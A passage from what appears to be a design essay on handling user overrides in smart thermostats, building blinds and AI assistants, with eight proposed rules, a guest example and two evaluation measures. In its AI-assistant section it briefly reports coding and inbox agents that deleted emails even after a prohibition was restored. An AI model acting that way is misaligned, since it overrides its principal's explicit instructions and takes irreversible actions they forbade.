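Approval is also useful only to the extent that users understand what they are approving. Google's *How Nest Thermostats Can Maximize Energy Savings* promotes its suggested adjustments as so subtle that "you might not even notice them". This is reassuring about comfort, but a user who can't feel a change has no reminder that they agreed to it.

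### Eight rules

These experiments and the failures in earlier sections suggest eight rules. "Partly tested" in the table means people have tried something close to the rule, in an experiment or an acted scene. The other rules are inferences from observed failures or existing practice. None of the tests measured whether a lasting wish stayed in effect longer.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Closest evidence | Status |
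|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | People fight the automation or switch it off | In Trondheim, people rated the light worse in a room where they couldn't move the blind | Partly tested |
| Show the scope and end time | P13's 75 °F evening ended early | People were more satisfied when signals showed what the blinds were doing | Partly tested |
| Ask about scope only when the answer changes what happens | A visitor's temperature became P16's routine | Yang and Newman's doubt about labelling, and the calculation below | Inferred |
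| Keep explicit instructions apart from inferred habits | A memory update turns "just this once" into a rule | Coding agents complied more often with scoped rules that software checked | Partly tested for AI assistants, inferred for buildings |
| Announce a reversion before or when it happens | Lamps dim too gradually for anyone to object | Meerbeek and colleagues' signals showed what the blinds were about to do | Partly tested |
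| Record who changed what and why | A controller treated a disagreement in a workshop as one person's changing taste | Field cases of misread overrides | Inferred |
| Allow restoration in one step | People lose a setting and can't easily get it back | Huang and colleagues' participants wanted the room warm before any explanation | Partly tested |
| Let safety limits prevail openly | A blind rises in strong wind and the user's position is lost | Building controllers keep the lower-priority command in its slot | Inferred |

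A system can carry out a command at once without having to learn from it. Guillemin let every command take effect directly so that users would feel in control, even when the controller later discounted the command. If an air conditioner has to stay off for a few minutes to protect its compressor, the display should show the delay, or the user may turn the dial again.

Whether to ask about scope is a question of cost, and the earlier symbols still serve (*p* for the chance of a standing preference, *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the costs of wrongly learning and wrongly forgetting). Without asking, the best the system can do is choose the cheaper mistake. Let *k* be the cost of interrupting the user and *u* the chance that they don't know the answer. If people who do know answer correctly, asking is worthwhile when

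*k* < (1 − *u*) × min[(1 − *p*)*c*₁, *pc*₂].

Suppose each mistake causes 10 units of annoyance, *p* is 0.3 and a third of users can't yet answer the question. The right-hand side is ⅔ × 3 = 2, so the question is worth asking if it causes 1 unit of annoyance, but not if it causes 3. If *p* is 0.02, the value of asking falls to about 0.13, and even a slight interruption outweighs it.

When the user turns the dial, the system rarely has to ask right away whether the change is an exception or a standing preference. If someone chooses 22 °C at six in the evening, the room should be at 22 °C for the next few hours either way. The answer starts to matter when the system is about to return to its old setting. By then the user may know more, which lowers *u*. The system can announce the reversion and ask about scope in a single message, such as "Going back to 20 °C at 22:30. Keep 22?"

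An assistant should keep the user's instructions and the habits it infers in two separate lists. An inferred habit should never overwrite an instruction. Only a later instruction, an end date or a safety limit should be able to suspend an instruction. Auto-Schedule already treats hand-edited entries this way, but people like P17 also need to see that it does.

The reason for an override is the hardest item to record, because the user has to supply it. Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades*, asked 11 volunteers in an Italian office to give a reason in a phone app whenever they adjusted the blinds. The volunteers made only two or three adjustments a day on average, so the task was light, though they were probably more willing to give reasons than most users would be. A controller can work out when to reopen a blind if it has a record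 that someone closed it because of glare, but not from the blind's position alone.

The system can restore an earlier setting in one step only if it has saved that setting and its scope. A user who presses "undo" after a reversion should get back both the temperature and the hours it applied to. The same button should remove any unwanted entry the system has learned, which would make a wrongly learned exception much easier to correct.

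A safety limit should suspend an override without deleting it, as the sixteen priority slots do in large buildings. The display should give the reason and, if possible, the time the user's setting will return. A company shouldn't label energy saving as "safety." A utility event may deserve a high priority under the terms the customer accepted, but the display should call it a utility event.

### A guest who wants a cooler house

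Suppose a family like P16's has a guest who dislikes the heat. The learned schedule cools the house to 24 °C in the evening and lets it warm to 26 °C after 22:30. On Friday 3 July at 17:40, someone turns the dial to 21 °C. Cooling starts at once, and the display shows "21 °C until 22:30, then 26 °C", with a button to keep the setting longer. It doesn't show any questions yet.

At 22:15 it announces that the house will soon start to warm up and offers three choices: let the setting end, keep it for tonight or keep it until a date. The family chooses noon on Sunday 12 July, when the guest leaves, and picks "guest" from a short list of reasons. The thermostat now stores this record:

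| Field | Stored value | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Cooling setpoint from 24 °C to 21 °C | Shows what the user asked for |
| Made | Friday 3 July, 17:40, at the wall dial | Separates a person's change from an app's or a fault |
| Made by | Household, person not identified | Avoids guessing who turned the dial |
| Kind | Exception, stated by the user | Keeps it apart from inferred habits |
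| Reason | Guest (optional) | Explains the setting to anyone who finds it later |
| Scope | Whole house, all hours | Stops the 22:30 setting from replacing it |
| Ends | Sunday 12 July, 12:00 | Gives the exception a visible limit |
| Learn from it | No, including further changes during the visit | Protects the ordinary schedule |
| Restore to | The schedule as it stood on 3 July | Allows a return in one step |
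| May be suspended by | Equipment protection, utility events | Tells the user in advance what ranks higher |
| History | Empty so far | Records each suspension and return |

On Tuesday someone turns the dial to 20 °C. The house cools further, but the ordinary schedule stays the same because the record covers the whole visit. On Wednesday the utility raises the setpoint for two hours. The display shows the reason and when the family's setting will return, and the thermostat adds both changes to the history.

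On Sunday at nine, the thermostat notifies the family that the guest setting will end at noon. The family has found they sleep better in a cool house, so they choose to keep 21 °C at night. The thermostat closes the guest record and opens a new one for a standing night-time preference.

The family might instead ignore the message on the first Friday, and the house would warm up at 22:30 as announced. If they turned the dial to 21 °C again on Saturday evening, an older Nest would change the evening temperature for all seven days. Under these rules, the thermostat would prompt them before making that change, because a wrong guess would now affect the coming week.

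### A correction to an AI assistant

The design firm's owner, who has told the assistant never to email clients without asking, now writes, "Just send Dana the invoice, no need to check with me." The assistant sends it and adds to its reply, "I'll still ask before other client emails." This tells the owner that the exception covers only this email, at the moment when the owner can most easily object.

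The record for the original rule contains the owner's exact words, the date, the scope (all client emails, in every conversation) and the condition for ending it (the owner withdraws it). The invoice is listed under the rule as an exception that the assistant has used up. If the assistant rewrites its notes, it may edit the habits it has inferred, but it must not change this record.

To avoid losing the rule when it summarises a long conversation, the software can also compare the list of explicit instructions before and after, put back anything missing and tell the owner if it can't. A prohibition needs a further safeguard, because agents in Wang and colleagues' inbox test sometimes deleted emails even after the text was restored. The email tool itself should hold any message to a client until the owner approves it. The same record should show this hold, so that the owner can see why an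 email is waiting and release it with one click.

This design is inferred from failures reported in research on AI assistants. Separate tests support parts of it, such as checking scoped rules while the assistant works, but they don't show how often the complete record would prevent a mistaken email.

### Notification fatigue, stale rules and privacy

People may stop reading the messages. At the rate of manual changes that Kane and Sharma found among single occupants, a thermostat that asks after every change would ask 27 questions a month. Skipping changes that only replaced the person's own earlier setting lowers that to about 13. If the thermostat asks only about the 31% that users repeat in the invented example, it asks about four, and fewer once the answers have settled the common cases. This rough estimate suggests that good timing can remove most of the interruptions.

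Most announcements can stay on the display or in the reply the user is already reading. A phone alert makes sense when the system is about to suspend an explicit instruction, or when the user is away and would otherwise miss the change. Some people will ignore even these alerts, as the forgotten ThermoCoach email shows. If nobody answers, the system should follow the end time it displayed and leave the restore button in place, but it shouldn't count silence as approval.

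Explicit instructions can also become outdated, and a rule that protects them could preserve a mistake for years. Deleting instructions by age would also remove the ones that still work. It is better to ask the user about an instruction when they start acting against it. Liz's repeated overrides showed that the schedule she had approved no longer suited her, or never had. If she overrode the same entry three times in two weeks, for example, the system could show her the entry and offer to change it. Three is a starting point that a trial could adjust.

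Privacy is a more serious objection, because a log of who changed what and why also records who was at home and what they were doing. A log with names could also start family arguments. P10, for example, programmed his Nest by hand because he thought his relatives set needlessly high or low temperatures. Guillemin used the building's ordinary wall controls partly to avoid a "Big Brother" fear of being watched.

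The record should hold only what the system needs to act. For example, "guest until Sunday" is enough without the guest's name or the fact that she is pregnant. Giving a reason should be optional, and the system can delete the details once the exception is over and can no longer be undone. In a shared home, the system can often record "household" instead of the name of the person who made the override. It then can't tell whether two people disagree or one person changed their mind, so it should learn less from overrides it can't attribute. An office assistant may need to record who gave an instruction, because colleagues need to know who can withdraw it.

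### Two measures

A developer could check these rules with two figures. One is the share of reversions that users were told about:

notified share = reversions announced in ordinary use / all reversions after an override.

Suppose a thermostat ends 34 overrides at times shown on its display and undoes another six through unannounced schedule changes. Its notified share is 34/40, or 85%, but the six silent cases may include all the standing preferences. Developers should therefore report the share separately for expired timers, schedule changes, commands from other parties and lost records.

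A system can't count losses it didn't detect, such as an instruction missing from a summary. Testers would have to give it known overrides, wait, and check what happened to them. They should also ask a sample of users whether they remember the announcements, because a system could reach 100% by sending so many messages that nobody reads them.

The other figure is the number of times a user has to repeat an override before a change they want to keep becomes lasting. "Lasting" needs a definition, such as staying in force the next four times the change applies. Under Google's rule for older Nests, a similar change needs one repeat after the first week. In the worked example of Guillemin's lighting rule, someone who wanted 400 lux needed six repeats to bring the setpoint within 5% of that level. With the DELTA blind controller, no number of repeats would have made the change last.

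This count must include people who give up. Suppose ten users want a correction to last. Six have to repeat it once, two have to repeat it three times, and two give up after the second repeat. The average among the eight who succeed is 1.5 repeats, which looks good only because it excludes the two users the system served worst. The developer should report the 20% who gave up alongside the average.

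Researchers also need to know which preferences participants meant to last, and the logs don't record that. They could ask participants at the start what they want and for how long, then count how many times they have to repeat a correction. The same trial should count temporary exceptions that the system wrongly kept. Otherwise a thermostat that learned every turn of the dial would get a perfect score of zero repeats, even if it kept the house cold for P16's family after their daughter had gone home.
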